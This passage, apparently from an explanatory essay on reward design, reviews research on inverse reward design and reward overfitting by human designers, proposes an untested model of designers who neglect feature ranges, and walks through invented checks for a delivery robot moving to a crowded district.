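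*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by asking each question in a batch of environments and adding new batches as the agent meets new features. With one environment, the earlier method came close to the true reward after about 50 answers but never found it exactly. With batches, 10 to 30 answers were enough, or about 40 when some features appeared only in later batches. A cautious planner made the agent's rewards less uncertain along the way, but it sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal. The answers again came from a simulation, which made random errors of the kind the method is designed to handle.

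### Rewards fitted by trial and error

Inverse reward design assumes that the written weights at least work in training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed how experts write these weights. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

The researchers used a small game in which an agent must avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These numbers are the weights of a linear reward whose features are the number of steps spent in each condition.

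Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward in the setting where the designer tried it but loses over a wider range of settings. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed how strongly the agent discounted the future, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one. Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect.

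Thirty experts then had an hour each to design a reward. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since a submission had to do much worse with only one algorithm to count.

The effect of the layout is more relevant to the robot's move. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the experts' rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave 0.5 points for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for each step it was neither. The best policy was to go and eat when the food was close. When the food was nine steps away, the agent was likely to be thirsty again before it had eaten much,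 so it earned more by staying by the water and collecting 0.5 points a step.

Most of the experts (83 percent) compared how good the four conditions were, and only 30 percent mentioned how the points would add up over time. They judged the value of a step without considering how many steps there would be, which resembles stating an attribute's importance without knowing its range. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for treating written rewards as evidence. But inverse reward design assumes that errors are independent, and most of these experts made the same error.

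### A designer who neglects ranges

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work. The three extensions keep the original error model, in which the designer deviates at random from the best weights for the training environment. Villin and colleagues allow for imperfect experts, as do Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, but only by adding a term to the possible loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an analysis of agents that maximize an approximate reward, assumes that the approximation does not depend on the environment once the true reward is fixed. A designer who underadjusts for ranges would violate that assumption, and this literature seems to have no model of such a designer.

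A simple one might look like this (an illustration that nobody has tested). Let R0ᵢ be the range of feature i that the designer pictures and Rᵢ the actual range. A designer with range sensitivity s states the weights

kᵢ ∝ wᵢ × R0ᵢ^(1−s) × Rᵢ^s

At s = 1 these are the correct range weights, and at s = 0 the designer ignores the actual range. Dividing each one by Rᵢ gives the per-unit weight used in the reward, which is proportional to wᵢ × (R0ᵢ/Rᵢ)^(1−s).

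The robot's operator pictures the first district while setting weights for the crowded one, and gets only the range of close passes wrong, by a factor of ten. The reward then treats one close pass as equivalent to 10^s minutes. In this example, Fischer's figure for direct importance ratings corresponds to s = 0.32, or 2.1 minutes per close pass, and the figure for swing weighting corresponds to s = 0.82, or 6.6 minutes.

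Undoing the error requires the stated weights, the actual ranges, s, and the pictured ranges:

wᵢ ∝ kᵢ / (R0ᵢ^(1−s) × Rᵢ^s)

The designer can find s by asking for the weights in two districts. If the weight on close passes is 2 times the weight on time in the first district and 4.2 times in the crowded one, then 10^s is 2.1 and s is 0.32. But asking about more districts will never reveal the pictured range, because wᵢ and R0ᵢ appear only as a product. The answers determine only that product, just as they determined only a combination of minutes and cents on flat ground.

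The table shows the penalty per close pass that the designer would infer from the operator's answers, depending on the range the designer thinks the operator pictured. The pictured range for time is 20 minutes throughout.

| Assumed range of close passes | Minutes per close pass if s = 0.32 | Minutes per close pass if s = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25.7 | 12.8 |
| 0 to 4 (correct) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
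| 0 to 40 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

A bad guess about the range can change the robot's route if the operator gave importance ratings. If the operator answered a good question instead, the trade-off stays above 3 minutes even with a bad guess, and the robot still takes the long detour. The designer would do better to improve the question than to correct the answers to a poor one. It also helps to ask the operator to describe the worst trip they had in mind.

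Inverse reward design depends on the same fact, because M should be the environment that the designer pictured. Suppose the operator's answers give a close pass a weight of 1 minute, which leads to the direct route, and the robot wrongly assumes that the operator checked this weight against trips in the crowded district. If the true weight is 10 minutes, the operator would have made a 40-minute mistake. With β = 1, the formula gives such a mistake a probability of less than one in a million billion, so the robot would practically rule out the true weight. Reading the same answers over a range of 0 to 4 close passes would have given 10 minutes.

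The formula suits a designer who adjusts weights while watching what the robot does. An operator who has only answered a questionnaire has not seen the trips that result from the answers, so the robot should not treat those answers as tested.

### Checking the robot before it moves

Before the move, the designer can run simulated trips in the crowded district and compare their features with those of trips in the first district. The figures here are again invented.

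| Feature | First district | Crowded district | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 | None |
| Energy, cents | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60 | None, unless energy now varies separately from time |
| Close passes | 0 to 4 | 0 to 40 | How many minutes is it worth to avoid one? Is that the same with 30 others on the trip? |
| Speed when passing, km/h | 4 to 6 | 4 to 15 | Is a close pass worth the same at 15 km/h? |
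| Road crossings | None | 0 to 3 | How many minutes is it worth to avoid one? |

The designer should also check whether each difference between two new trips is a linear combination of differences between old ones, because ranges alone do not show which features used to vary together. The check is a routine calculation in linear algebra. The designer should ask a question about any difference that fails it and about any feature that hardly varied before.

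The designer then restates the weights as trade-offs that the operator can reject. A weight of 0.93 for close passes is hard to judge, so the designer instead says that the robot will walk ten minutes further to avoid one close pass. The designer should also ask the independence questions at the new extremes. If the operator's answers differ at 5 and 15 km/h, the designer should change the feature before asking for any more weights.

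Conflicting weights for a close pass don't matter as long as they all stay above 3 minutes, but the weight for a road crossing can affect which route is better. Suppose a new route takes 15 minutes with 1 close pass and 1 road crossing, and uses as much energy as the long detour, which takes 20 minutes with 3 close passes. If each close pass counts as 10 minutes, the totals without the crossing are 25 minutes for the new route and 50 for the detour. The designer therefore needs to know only whether avoiding the crossing is worth more than 25 minutes, which is easier to answer than what its exact weight should be.

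Finally, the designer can calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for a few new pairs of trips from the crowded district, including some pairs that a competent robot would have to choose between. Brown and colleagues call such a set of comparisons a kind of "driver's test". In a driving simulation with simulated human answers, one of their tests identified acceptable rewards with perfect accuracy using six comparisons. In a small pilot with answers from real people, accuracy was 72 percent, so passing such a test is not strong evidence on its own.

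If the operator can't yet say how much weight a road crossing should get, the robot can keep to the long detour. If crossings turn out to be harmless, the detour will have wasted the equivalent of 25 minutes a trip.
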